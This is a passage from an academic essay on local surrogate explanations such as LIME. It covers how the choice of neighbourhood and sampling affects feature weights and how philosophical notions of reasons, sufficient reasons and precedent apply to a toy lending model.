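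LIME's default width grows with the square root of the number of features. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the formula, which implies that a neighbour that differs from the case on every feature still gets about half the weight of one that matches on every feature. LIME's software for tables also draws neighbours from the whole range of the data, not just from near the case. With default settings, a "local" explanation therefore reflects much of the target's overall behaviour.

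A very small width causes a different problem. Gaudel and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a classifier's output for one wine and found that a width of 0.1 set every weight to zero. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, describe how a small width can remove all the information. LIME splits each numerical feature into bands and records only whether a neighbour falls in the same band as the case. If only the closest neighbours count, they all fall in the same bands as the case, so the recorded values don't vary and the best surrogate is a constant.

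*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a width of 0.1 to keep its explanations local. This width won't necessarily produce zeros there, because its effect depends on the software and on the number and scale of the features. But the right width is hard to determine. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that the true local importance of a feature is unknown in real applications, so there is nothing to tune the width against. Picking the width with the highest fidelity doesn't solve this, because measuring fidelity requires first choosing a neighbourhood.

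### How a setting can erase a feature

Garreau and von Luxburg's first analysis covers a simplified version of LIME. If the target is linear, LIME gives each feature a weight proportional to the target's own weight for it, and features that the target doesn't use get a weight of zero. But the ratio between the two weights differs from feature to feature. In one test, the target was 10 times the first feature minus 10 times the second, and it didn't use the other eight. With a width of 1, LIME gave the first two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although they mattered equally. With a width of 0.53, the second feature's weight vanished but the first's did not.

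The bands cause this. Suppose a lender's score rises steadily from 0 for an applicant with no income to 1 for an applicant who earns €100,000, and the neighbours' incomes are spread evenly over that range. For an applicant who earns €55,000, LIME compares the average score inside the applicant's income band with the average outside it.

| Number of bands | Applicant's band | Average score inside | Average score outside | Weight |
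|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | €50,000–75,000 | 0.625 | 0.458 | 0.17 |
| 5 | €40,000–60,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With five bands, the richer and poorer neighbours outside the band cancel out, so the explanation omits the only feature that matters. In the simplified version of LIME, changing the width can produce the same result by shifting the balance between neighbours above and below the band.

Garreau and von Luxburg studied the default software in their follow-up. In that software, the width cannot cancel a weight if the target is linear, but the number of bands can. For a case in the middle of the data, going from four bands to five set all ten weights close to zero. With non-linear targets, the width matters again. For a model trained on wine data, one feature's weight changed from positive to negative as the width varied, so a reader could draw opposite conclusions about that feature depending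 on the width.

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, at which the weights stabilize, and they consider the default satisfactory. This is sensible if the goal is stable weights, but the stability comes from averaging over much of the input space, which a local explanation is supposed to avoid.

### Sampling around the decision boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that the neighbourhood is often in the wrong place, whatever its width. They ran LIME on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, where the boundary between the target's two answers bends sharply. For three cases far apart, LIME drew nearly parallel lines that followed the overall trend rather than the nearby boundary, because features that matter everywhere hid those that matter only locally.

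Their alternative, Local Surrogate, samples around the boundary:

1. It generates points in a growing ball around the case until it finds one that gets the opposite decision from the target.
2. It draws new points evenly from a second ball, centred on the point it found.
3. It fits a linear surrogate to the target's outputs for these new points.

Laugel and colleagues measured fidelity in a small ball around the original case. Their targets were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They scored a surrogate by the chance that it ranks a random point the forest puts in one class above a random point the forest puts in the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

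| Data set | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width was nearly enough for the crescents but helped little on the real data sets. This is good evidence that moving the neighbourhood matters more than shrinking it, at least for explaining what separates one decision from the other. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists later variants that follow the same idea, such as US-LIME, which generates neighbours and then concentrates on those near the boundary.

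Poyiadzi and colleagues object that the size of the second ball is still arbitrary, and that one boundary point may not be enough. Applicant A illustrates the second objection. Two of A's neighbours are equally close and get refused, one without a steady income and one with high debt. If the builder centres the four-case fit on the neighbour without a steady income, income gets a weight of 1 and the other facts get 0. Centring it on the neighbour with high debt instead gives low debt and a guarantor a weight of 1 each, and income 0. A could receive either explanation, depending on which neighbour the search finds first.

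### Where the surrogate is fitted and where it is checked

The inputs used to build a surrogate need not be the ones used to test it. Burger calls them the fitting distribution and the evaluation distribution, and measures disagreement as the average of (*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))² over the evaluation distribution, where *g* is the surrogate and *f* the target. Since it's hard to tell whether a disagreement of, say, 0.05 is good, Burger also defines Target-Model Skill:

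TMS = 1 − D(*g*, *f*) / D(*r*, *f*)

Here D is the disagreement and *r* is a simple reference predictor, such as one that always returns the target's average output on the fitting data. A score of 1 means the surrogate matches the target exactly, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative score means it does worse.

The four-case surrogate for applicant A has a skill of 1 on the cases used to fit it. Over all eight applicants, it is off by a full point for three, so its disagreement is 3/8. The reference predictor always returns 0.5 and has a disagreement of 1/4. The surrogate's skill is therefore 1 − 0.375/0.25, or −0.5.

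Burger's first experiment also used two crescents, with a neural network as the target. Burger picked 50 cases where the network was almost undecided. For each case, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate (a linear model whose output is converted to a probability) to 3,000 random neighbours and tested it on 4,500 new ones.

| Distance from the case | Share of test neighbours | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
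|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

The surrogate was least accurate near the case it was meant to explain, where the disagreement was twice the overall figure. Few neighbours were that close, so they had little effect on the average. At the case itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. Burger chose difficult cases and gave all neighbours equal weight in the fit, so other surrogates may do better near their cases. Koriche and colleagues remove the error at the case itself by accepting only surrogates that match the target's output there.

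### Neighbours that could not exist

Random changes can also produce people who could not exist. In a second experiment, Burger took 250 people from American census data and generated 5,000 neighbours for each by adding random noise to five numerical features. About 73 percent of the neighbours broke a physical constraint, mostly by having negative capital gains or losses, which the data record as zero or more. Most people have neither, and noise added to zero is negative half the time, so at least one of the two values turns negative in three cases out of four.

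Burger also tried noise that preserved the correlations between features, and the rate stayed at 73 percent. Preserving correlations helps with a different problem, combinations that are possible but very unusual. When Burger varied the radius and perimeter of tumours independently, 66 percent of the results were unusual for the real data, compared with 12 percent when the two varied together. Drawing neighbours from the 150 most similar real people broke no constraints. LIME's sampler broke them in 0.2 percent of cases, but Burger tested it on different features, which left out capital gains and losses.

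Impossible neighbours matter because the target was trained on real records. Those records don't determine its output for someone with negative capital gains, yet the surrogate's weights have to fit that output too. A robustness test may use strange inputs on purpose, as Burger notes, but there is no such reason to use them in an explanation given to a loan applicant.

More realistic neighbours don't determine which weights are right, though. In a third experiment, Burger explained a random forest's outputs for 250 people with LIME's fitting procedure and varied only the source of the neighbours. Burger tested every surrogate on the 50 nearest real people who weren't used in the fitting. The baseline resampled whole records from the 150 nearest real people, and its squared disagreement was 0.00642.

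| Source of neighbours | Squared disagreement | Top feature differs from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Second draw from the same records | 0.00642 | 8.0% |
| Numerical features shuffled | 0.00641 | 16.4% |
| Categorical features shuffled | 0.00658 | 17.6% |
| All features shuffled | 0.00656 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.01718 | 90.0% |

Shuffling all the features changed the top-ranked feature for one person in five, while fidelity barely changed. Some of this change is sampling noise, since a second draw from the same records changed the top feature for 8 percent. With LIME's own sampler, the top feature changed for nine people in ten, and fidelity was much worse. That comparison is less controlled, because LIME draws from the whole data set while the others draw from nearby records, which resemble the test cases more closely.

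### Neighbours written by language models

For texts, language models can supply more realistic neighbours than random deletion. In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) had a language model write whole neighbouring sentences, which can use words missing from the original and cover every class the classifier can assign. But a free paraphrase may change the vocabulary, tone and syntax all at once, and a linear surrogate then can't separate their effects on the output.

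*LIME-LLM* sets stricter limits on each neighbour, fixing which words must stay and asking a language model to replace only the others. Half of the 20 neighbours should keep the classifier's original answer, and half should change it. For 150 texts, the paper compared the resulting explanations with the words human annotators had marked as important. The score is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one.

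| Task | LIME | LLiMe | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.510 | 0.439 | 0.681 |
| Hate speech | 0.336 | 0.480 | 0.627 |
| Grammar | 0.255 | 0.391 | 0.598 |

The gains over LIME are large, although 0.598 is still not far above guessing. However, the annotators marked the words that mattered to them, and the classifier may have relied on others. The method may even favour words that people would pick. To get a different answer, it tends to replace words already thought to be important, such as strong sentiment words, which could give those words larger weights.

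The choice of language model matters too. On sentiment, the score was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86 percent of the hate speech texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. The neighbourhood then depends on a second opaque system, which determines both what text can be generated and what counts as a natural alternative.

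*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses the closest existing records by Hamming distance instead of generated neighbours. Real records certainly describe possible cases, but the nearest one may differ from the case in several facts at once, so that the builder again cannot separate their effects.

### Which differences matter

These methods mostly measure geometric closeness, meaning how far apart two descriptions are. The principle that like cases should be treated alike uses a different idea of similarity, in which two applicants are alike if they differ in nothing that ought to affect the decision. For a lender, two applicants who differ only in their sex are alike, but two who differ only in whether they recently went bankrupt are not, even though the Hamming distance is one in both pairs.

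The neighbourhood has to include differences that ought not to matter. If the builder never varies an applicant's sex, the surrogate gives it no weight even when the target relies on it. To check whether the target treats like cases alike, the builder has to hold the relevant facts fixed and vary the irrelevant ones. If the output changes, the target is treating like cases differently. The builder can't use the target to determine what is relevant either, because the purpose of the surrogate is to show what matters to the target.

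A person has to choose which inputs count as similar, and the right choice depends on who is asking. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of a customer who is refused credit and wants to know how they differ from similar customers who were accepted. That customer needs neighbours on the other side of the decision boundary. A regulator looking for discrimination needs pairs that differ in a protected characteristic, drawn from the full range of applicants.

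In practice, whoever set the software's defaults often chooses the neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the neighbourhood and the other assumptions along with the weights. Applicant A could then see that the guarantor's zero came from a comparison with only three other applicants, though the report wouldn't show which neighbourhood is right. Without such a rule, a lender could try several neighbourhoods and publish the surrogate that gives an embarrassing feature no weight. That surrogate's fidelity could still be perfect, as it was when the guarantor got zero weight.

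## What it takes for a consideration to be a system's reason

The guarantor had a weight of 0.25 in one surrogate for applicant A and 0 in another. Whether either number describes one of the lender's reasons depends on what "reason" means, and philosophers use the word in three senses.

### Three senses of "reason"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three senses of "reason" by the questions they answer. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which someone acted. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why they acted.

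The entry's example is a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. If the tax will reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason for it, whatever the Chancellor has in mind. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit is her motivating reason, but it doesn't count in favour of the tax. The fact that she believes the tax will help the company is an explanatory reason, because it explains what she did even if the company ends up losing money. But in making the decision, she weighed the benefit to the company rather than her own beliefs.

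In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank customer called Lucie who applies for a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank refuses her. The bank can't tell her what counted against her. It might have been her low income, her late card payments in her early twenties, or the fact that she follows fans of French film on Twitter.

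Late payments are a plausible normative reason to refuse a mortgage, whether or not SmartCredit responded to them. The explanatory reasons include anything that helps explain the score of 550, such as programmers having trained the network to reproduce the scores of human credit assessors. A motivating reason would be a consideration in light of which SmartCredit scored the applicant, and Cappelen and Dever leave open whether a machine can have motivating reasons.

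Cappelen and Dever think that Lucie is entitled to a reason that justifies the refusal. A surrogate can't provide such a reason on its own. It is fitted to the target's outputs, so it is evidence about explanatory reasons. It might show that late payments lowered Lucie's score, but not that they should have.

### Causes, attributions and justifications

Something can help cause a decision without telling anyone much about it. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, accept that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason why a bank refused a loan. They deny that it explains the refusal, any more than "Because I said so" explains to a child why there is no more candy. In their view, a reason explains something only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, helps the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true.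 The right answer to a question can therefore depend on why it is asked. A car is red both because of the wavelengths it reflects and because the dealer had no other colour, but only the first answer is relevant in a physics lesson.

A person's action can also have a cause without having a motivating reason. The philosopher Warren Quinn describes someone who turns on a radio out of a brute disposition, without seeing anything in favor of doing so. The disposition causes the action, but the person doesn't seem to be acting for a reason.

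A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed to an output. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) gives the example of Nora, a competent job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. A saliency map might highlight the parts of her CV that most influenced the algorithm, but it would not explain why anyone should trust the prediction. To explain that, the company needs a justification, meaning normative reasons strong enough to support the decision. An attribution can be accurate even if the decision has no such justification.

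Attributions can also mislead people who want to act on them. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) describes a lender that approves anyone whose income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Customers with savings of over a million also rent a safety deposit box. A model trained on the lender's past decisions could correctly learn that everyone with a box gets a loan, and "has a safety deposit box" would even qualify as an anchor with perfect precision. But the lender's formula ignores the box, so renting one wouldn't get a poorer applicant a loan.

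### Five conditions on a surrogate's parts

When neighbours lost half their weight for each fact on which they differed from A, the surrogate gave low debt a weight of 0.44. To be read as a reason, this part of the surrogate has to offer five things:

1. Content in terms that the recipient shares. Applicant A knows what low debt is. "Without content, there are no reasons," as Cappelen and Dever put it.
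2. A direction. The weight is positive, so low debt counts for approval and not against it.
3. A weight relative to other considerations. Low debt matters more here than a guarantor, at 0.22, and less than steady income, at 0.78.
4. Support for claims about what would have happened otherwise. With high debt, A would have got a refusal. Beckers takes this condition from the philosopher James Woodward, who thinks that an explanation should show what difference it would have made if the facts had been different.
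5. Some generality. Low debt should also count in favour of other applicants who resemble A in the relevant ways.

The idea of weight has limits even for human reasons. Some philosophers deny that reasons simply add up, and some think that certain moral reasons silence competing reasons instead of outweighing them. Similarly, nothing can make up for the lack of a steady income in the toy lender's decisions, but a linear surrogate can represent this only as a large weight.

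In a network that recognises stop signs in photographs, a single pixel fails most of the conditions. A driver can understand that a particular pixel is bright, but not what its brightness has to do with stop signs. Darkening that pixel alone will usually not change the classification. If the camera moves slightly, the same pixel may show sky instead of the sign, so its weight doesn't carry over to the next photograph.

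LIME's patches of similar pixels are better candidates for reasons, since a driver might well mention a red, eight-sided patch. But the network may not be responding to what the driver sees there. Cappelen and Dever argue that such a network detects some complicated property of the numbers in the image, called S, that perhaps no human could grasp. A few bits of tape that a driver would ignore can make a network misclassify a stop sign, so a sign can be a stop sign even when its image lacks S. If the network is responding to S, the surrogate has content that the driver shares but the network lacks.

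A postcode that acts as a proxy for race is harder to judge. Suppose a lender's system has no input for race but marks down postcodes where most residents are of one race. The postcode has a direction and a weight, and it counts the same way for everyone who lives there. It also supports a counterfactual claim, since the same applicant would have scored higher with another address. The trouble is that the applicant reads a fact about an address, when the weight may come from the postcode's correlation with race in the training data.

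Whether race made a difference depends on what the builder holds fixed. If only the applicant's race changes, the score stays the same. But race can affect where people live, and if the address changes too, the score may change. Beckers therefore wants explanations to specify which facts must be left alone for the explanation to hold. In the savings example, an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 lead to savings of 40,000, which is enough for a loan. An applicant who learns that this income and deposit are sufficient might spend 20,000 of the savings, and the lender would then refuse the loan.

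Following fans of French film meets all five conditions. Suppose a surrogate shows that it lowered Lucie's score by 12 points, more than her income did. She knows what this factor means, which way it counted and by how much. She and other customers would have scored higher without it. Yet she has no idea what it has to do with repaying a mortgage. The five conditions are therefore enough for an explanatory reason, but not for a normative one.

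Adding a sixth condition, that the recipient can see how the fact bears on the decision, would be a mistake if it led builders to leave out features whose relevance the recipient can't see. Lucie has more cause to complain about a penalty for her taste in films than about one for late payments, but she can complain about the film penalty only if the surrogate includes it.

### Applicant B: reasons that nothing depends on

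Applicant B, for whom all three facts hold, is a problem for Condition 4. B would still be approved after losing either low debt or the guarantor, so a linear surrogate fitted to B and B's nearest neighbours gives both facts a weight of 0, even though B would not be approved after losing both. Philosophers call an outcome like B's approval overdetermined, because it has more support than necessary.

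A consideration can be a reason even if removing it would not change the outcome. Otherwise, steady income would be the only reason here, and low debt and the guarantor would not count, yet the lender refuses applicants who have a steady income and nothing else.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the same problem using an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote affects the result, but some of the votes must have caused it. They count a vote as a cause if the result would depend on it after some change to the other votes. If five of the other voters had chosen the opponent, the score would have been 6–5 and each of the six remaining votes would have been decisive. They also define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes needed to make it decisive. Each vote in the 11–0 election gets 1/6.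 For B, steady income is already decisive and gets 1. Low debt becomes decisive once the guarantor is removed, so it gets 1/2, and so does the guarantor.

Shapley values also give both facts some credit. The calculation used earlier for A assigns 0.458 to B's steady income and 0.083 each to B's low debt and guarantor. For A, who has no guarantor, low debt contributed 0.292.

It therefore makes sense to count both facts as reasons for B's approval, though B could lose either one and still be approved. Losing the steady income is the only single change that would get B refused, but the approval rests on the steady income and at least one of the other two facts. Beckers distinguishes counterfactual explanations, which identify a change that would alter the outcome, from sufficient explanations, which identify conditions that guarantee it. A list of what would change the outcome could harm B.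 If B saw two weights of zero, released the guarantor and then borrowed heavily, the next application would fail.

A further question is how the system reached its answer. Suppose the lender's program checks debt first and looks for a guarantor only if debt is high. It would never check whether B has a guarantor. Chockler and Halpern describe a parallel case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, but only Suzy's throw is a cause. A program that checked for a guarantor first would give the same recommendations for all eight applicants, so the outputs can't show which fact led to the recommendation for B. Similarly, a person might have two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and act on only one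 of them.

### Reasons that vary from case to case

Low debt contributed more to A's approval than to B's, although it is the same fact. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that reasons of every kind can vary like this. Under holism, which he sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, a fact that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason for the opposite. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who knows they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy's point is that the red look is then no reason at all to believe the thing is red, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one.

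Dancy also separates reasons from enabling conditions. A promise is a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if someone extracted it by force. The absence of force is a condition that allows the promise to be a reason, not a further reason to keep it.

A guarantor's effect is holistic in the toy lender's system, since it changes the decision only for applicants with a steady income and high debt. The global weight of 0.25 is an average that doesn't match the effect for any individual applicant. Local weights can vary with the applicant. When the surrogate is fitted to an applicant and their three nearest neighbours, it gives the guarantor a weight of 0 for A and 1 for the approved applicant with high debt.

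Holism doesn't support any particular set of local weights, though. It is a thesis about what counts in favour of what, and a system may well vary a weight when it shouldn't. Local weights also don't separate reasons from enabling conditions. For the approved applicant with high debt, steady income and the guarantor both get a weight of 1. Perhaps the guarantor is the reason and the income only enables it, but the lender's outputs would be the same if it were the other way round.

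Dancy's opponents, called generalists, think that moral thought depends on principles, and many of them hold that a genuine reason counts the same way wherever it occurs. One way to find out how a fact counts is to ask what the decision would be if that fact were the only relevant one. Dancy compares this to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by imagining the match without any other players. The test also fails for the toy lender. It refuses every applicant who has just one of the three facts, so by this test none of the facts would count.

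One of the generalists' better replies, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), is that the whole reason includes its conditions. The reason is then "a guarantor, for someone with a steady income and high debt" rather than just "a guarantor", and it favours approval every time. Dancy objects that such a combination guarantees only that it contains a reason. Another worry is that very long reasons rarely recur. If a system uses hundreds of features, a reason that included all its conditions might fit only one customer.

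Other generalists accept holism but say that a rule can still describe how reasons vary. The toy lender shows that this is possible, since one sentence covers all eight cases even though the guarantor's effect depends on the other facts. In a loose sense, every program contains such a rule, because it determines an output for every input. But generalists and holists mostly agree that a principle has to explain something and leave out irrelevant detail, and a list of 330 million weights does neither. Researchers have to examine each system to find out whether a shorter rule exists.

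Many holists deny that any finite formula combines reasons into a verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker argues that "counting in favour" then has no clear meaning. A linear local surrogate avoids this problem because its weights add up to a prediction, which gives them a meaning. The addition only has to hold within the surrogate's neighbourhood, so the weights can differ elsewhere.

Even holists accept that if a fact counts in one case and not in another, some other difference between the cases must explain it. Applicant A could fairly ask why a guarantor would have made no difference, when it decided the outcome for the applicant with high debt. A's low debt had already done what the guarantor did for the other applicant. Neither applicant's surrogate contains this explanation, because it comes from comparing the two.

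## Surrogates made of rules, weighed considerations and precedents

A linear surrogate assigns a number to every fact, and the reader then has to work out whether that number describes a reason. Some models don't require this step because their parts are designed to be reasons. Logicians build these models from sets of facts that settle a decision, choice theorists from rankings of considerations, and researchers in AI and law from precedents.

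### Facts that settle a decision

A sufficient reason, like the anchor found earlier for applicant A, is a set of facts that fixes the output whatever the other facts are. None of its facts can be removed without losing this guarantee, though a different sufficient reason may have fewer facts. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) applied this idea to classifiers in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, and Darwiche and Hirth (2020) built a wider theory on it in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*.

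To find a sufficient reason for applicant A's approval, we start with all three facts and try to drop them one at a time:

1. Dropping "no guarantor" leaves steady income and low debt. The lender approves both of the applicants who have these, so the missing guarantor can go.
2. Dropping low debt as well leaves only steady income. The lender refuses one of the four applicants who have it, so low debt has to stay.
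3. Dropping steady income instead leaves only low debt. The lender refuses two of those four applicants, so steady income has to stay too.

A's only sufficient reason is therefore steady income with low debt. Applicant B has all three facts, so the result depends on which one is dropped first. Dropping the guarantor first gives the same reason as A's, while dropping low debt first gives steady income with a guarantor. B therefore has two sufficient reasons. One includes low debt and the other includes the guarantor, though both facts got zero weight in the surrogate fitted to B's nearest neighbours.

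Darwiche and Hirth join a decision's sufficient reasons with "or" and call the result the complete reason. B's complete reason is "steady income, and either low debt or a guarantor". Steady income is in both of B's sufficient reasons, which makes it necessary.

Listing every sufficient reason can also expose discrimination that isn't apparent from a single decision. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that admits applicants with good grades to a college if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her sufficient reasons are good grades with the exam and good grades with the rich town. She would have been admitted wherever she came from, because she passed the exam, and a linear surrogate fitted to her and her nearest neighbours would give her home town a weight of zero. But Darwiche and Hirth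 prove that if a protected feature, such as home town, is part of any sufficient reason, the classifier must decide differently for some two applicants who differ only in protected features.

### Compiling the target

Trying every combination of facts is impossible for a large system. Shih and colleagues instead compile the classifier into a diagram of questions that leads to the same decision on every input. Their algorithm adds the features one at a time and splits the diagram on each answer. It then merges any two points from which the same remaining answers always lead to the same decision. For the toy lender, a full tree would contain seven questions. Merging leaves three: one about income, one about debt if income is steady, and one about a guarantor if debt is high.

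Darwiche and Hirth read the complete reason from such a diagram in two steps. At every question, they add a branch for the cases in which both answers lead to the decision being explained. They then delete every branch that relies on something that isn't true of the applicant. For B, this leaves steady income and either low debt or a guarantor. Without the added branch, the guarantor would disappear, because the question about guarantors appears only on the high-debt branch. The procedure takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, however many sufficient reasons there are.

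A sufficient reason from a compiled target holds for every possible input, so the builder doesn't have to choose a neighbourhood or account for sampling error. An anchor only has to hold for most inputs. If the threshold were 70 percent, "steady income" would be an anchor for A, even though the lender refuses one of the applicants who have it.

The guarantee covers the target's outputs but not the order in which it checks the facts. Compiling also requires access to the target's inner workings. The theory applies to Bayesian networks, decision trees, random forests and some types of neural networks (Darwiche, 2023, *Logic for Explainable AI*). A builder who can only submit queries could fit a decision tree to the target's outputs and compute the tree's sufficient reasons, but these would be exact only for the tree.

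Exact reasons can also be long. Shih and colleagues compiled a classifier that guesses the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes into a diagram with 630 nodes. Its size supports the warning in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) that a system is not explainable just because it is symbolic. For one Republican, the classifier's decision has 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest each contain nine votes. All 30 are correct, so someone still has to choose which to show him.

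*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) proposes that the builder rule out impossible cases, which makes reasons shorter. If nobody with high debt can apply to the toy lender without a guarantor, the lender approves every possible applicant who has a steady income. A's sufficient reason then shrinks to having a steady income.

### How hard sufficient reasons are to compute

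Compiling is hard even for simple targets. A naive Bayes classifier, like the one for the congressional votes, treats each feature as separate evidence. Shih and colleagues prove that compiling one is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve many problems for which nobody knows a fast method. They start from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals, and turn each number into a feature that counts for or against a "yes" by that amount. Exactly half of all possible inputs get a "yes" if no equal split exists, but fewer than half do if one exists, because some inputs then tie. Counting the "yes" cases in a compiled diagram is fast, so a fast way to compile the classifier would also solve the splitting problem quickly.

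For *n* yes/no features, the known upper limit on the size of a naive Bayes diagram grows like 2^(*n*/2). With 291 features, the number in nuFormer's table, 2^(*n*/2) is about 6 × 10^43. Actual diagrams can be much smaller, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

Finding a single sufficient reason can be much easier if the target is monotone, meaning that improving a fact never turns an approval into a refusal. The builder can then use one query to check whether a set of facts guarantees approval, by keeping those facts and making all the others as unfavourable as possible. For the toy lender, submitting A is enough to show that steady income and low debt guarantee approval, because A already lacks a guarantor. With 291 features, the builder can find a sufficient reason in 291 such queries, without looking inside the target.

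The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and several colleagues have worked out which other targets allow such shortcuts. Random forests do not, since Izza and Marques-Silva proved that finding even one sufficient reason for a forest's decision is NP-hard. They use a SAT solver, a program that searches for yes/no values satisfying a logical formula, to look for an input that has the chosen facts but gets a different decision. If the solver proves that none exists, the facts are sufficient.

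Listing all the sufficient reasons is a separate difficulty. Suppose a lender considers 20 pairs of facts and requires at least one from each pair. An applicant with all 40 facts has 2^20 sufficient reasons, or about a million, though the complete reason can be written in only 20 short clauses. This is why *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) works with the complete reason directly.

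### Ranking bundles of considerations

Sufficient reasons have no weights, so B's two reasons don't show whether low debt matters more to the lender than having a guarantor. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) explains a person's preferences by their motivating reasons and a "weighing relation" between combinations of those reasons. *Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List, 2013) applies the idea to observed choices. It explains someone's choices by specifying which properties of the options matter to them and how they rank bundles of those properties. The person picks an option whose bundle ranks highest.

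Dietrich and List had human choices in mind, but a builder could also fit such an account to the toy lender. For each applicant, the lender can either lend or not lend. The relevant properties are the three facts, and the ranking puts three bundles above "no loan": all three facts, steady income with low debt, and steady income with a guarantor. The other five bundles rank below it.

This account matches all eight decisions, whereas the best linear surrogate explains only 73 percent of the variation. In a ranking of bundles, a guarantor can count more for some applicants than for others.

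Once the builder has chosen the properties, the system's choices fit some ranking if they meet two conditions. Options with the same bundle must get the same treatment, and the choices must never form a circle, for instance by favouring one bundle over a second, the second over a third and the third over the first. The toy lender only compares each bundle with "no loan", so its decisions can't form a circle. Circles become possible if it can fund only one loan and has to choose between applicants. The lender's decisions fail the equal treatment condition if the builder leaves out guarantors, because the two applicants with a steady income and high debt then have the same bundle, yet the lender approves one and refuses the other.

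Meeting both conditions doesn't make the account unique. Here are three sets of points that all reproduce the lender's eight decisions:

| Steady income | Low debt | Guarantor | Points needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 11 |

Low debt counts five times as much as a guarantor in the second row and a fifth as much in the third. Further queries about approval could not distinguish the two rows, because the builder has already seen all eight cases. If a lender had to choose between A and the approved applicant with high debt, its choice would reveal which bundle it ranks higher.

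The builder also chooses which properties to use. Low debt and the guarantor could be replaced with a single property, "has some security", which is met by either one. Steady income and security would then explain all eight decisions, with two considerations instead of three. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a more troubling case. Someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, but the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. An account on which only the colour of the cup matters predicts the same choice, though colour is not one of this person's reasons. Serving the tea in a red cup too would distinguish the two accounts. For a lender, the equivalent of the red cup would be a second signature that appears on every form with a guarantor.

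Dietrich and List (2015), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, give the builder further freedom by letting reasons depend on the context. Suppose a lender looks at guarantors only during recessions. The builder could say that having a guarantor matters only in recessions, or that the property "has a guarantor during a recession" always matters. If the builder can adjust the list of relevant properties for every context, almost any behaviour will fit. An account that only reproduces recorded choices is "postdicting" rather than predicting, as the Paris School of Economics' summary of the paper puts it. Dietrich and List answer that properties can recur in new combinations, so an account fitted to some contexts also has implications for others.

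### Binding the target to its past decisions

Answering A's question about why a guarantor would have made no difference required a comparison with another applicant. Lawyers make such comparisons when they argue from precedent. If the lender approved A, it must also approve B, who has everything A had and a guarantor too. The philosopher John Horty built a formal model of this kind of reasoning, which is called a fortiori reasoning. In his result model, a new case must be decided the same way as a precedent if it is at least as strong for that outcome in every respect.

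The toy lender needs only four precedents. Approving A and the applicant with a steady income, high debt and a guarantor forces the approval of B. Refusing the applicant who has only a steady income, and the one who has everything except a steady income, forces the other refusals. Each of the two approved applicants has a different one of the lender's two sufficient reasons for approval, and nothing else in their favour.

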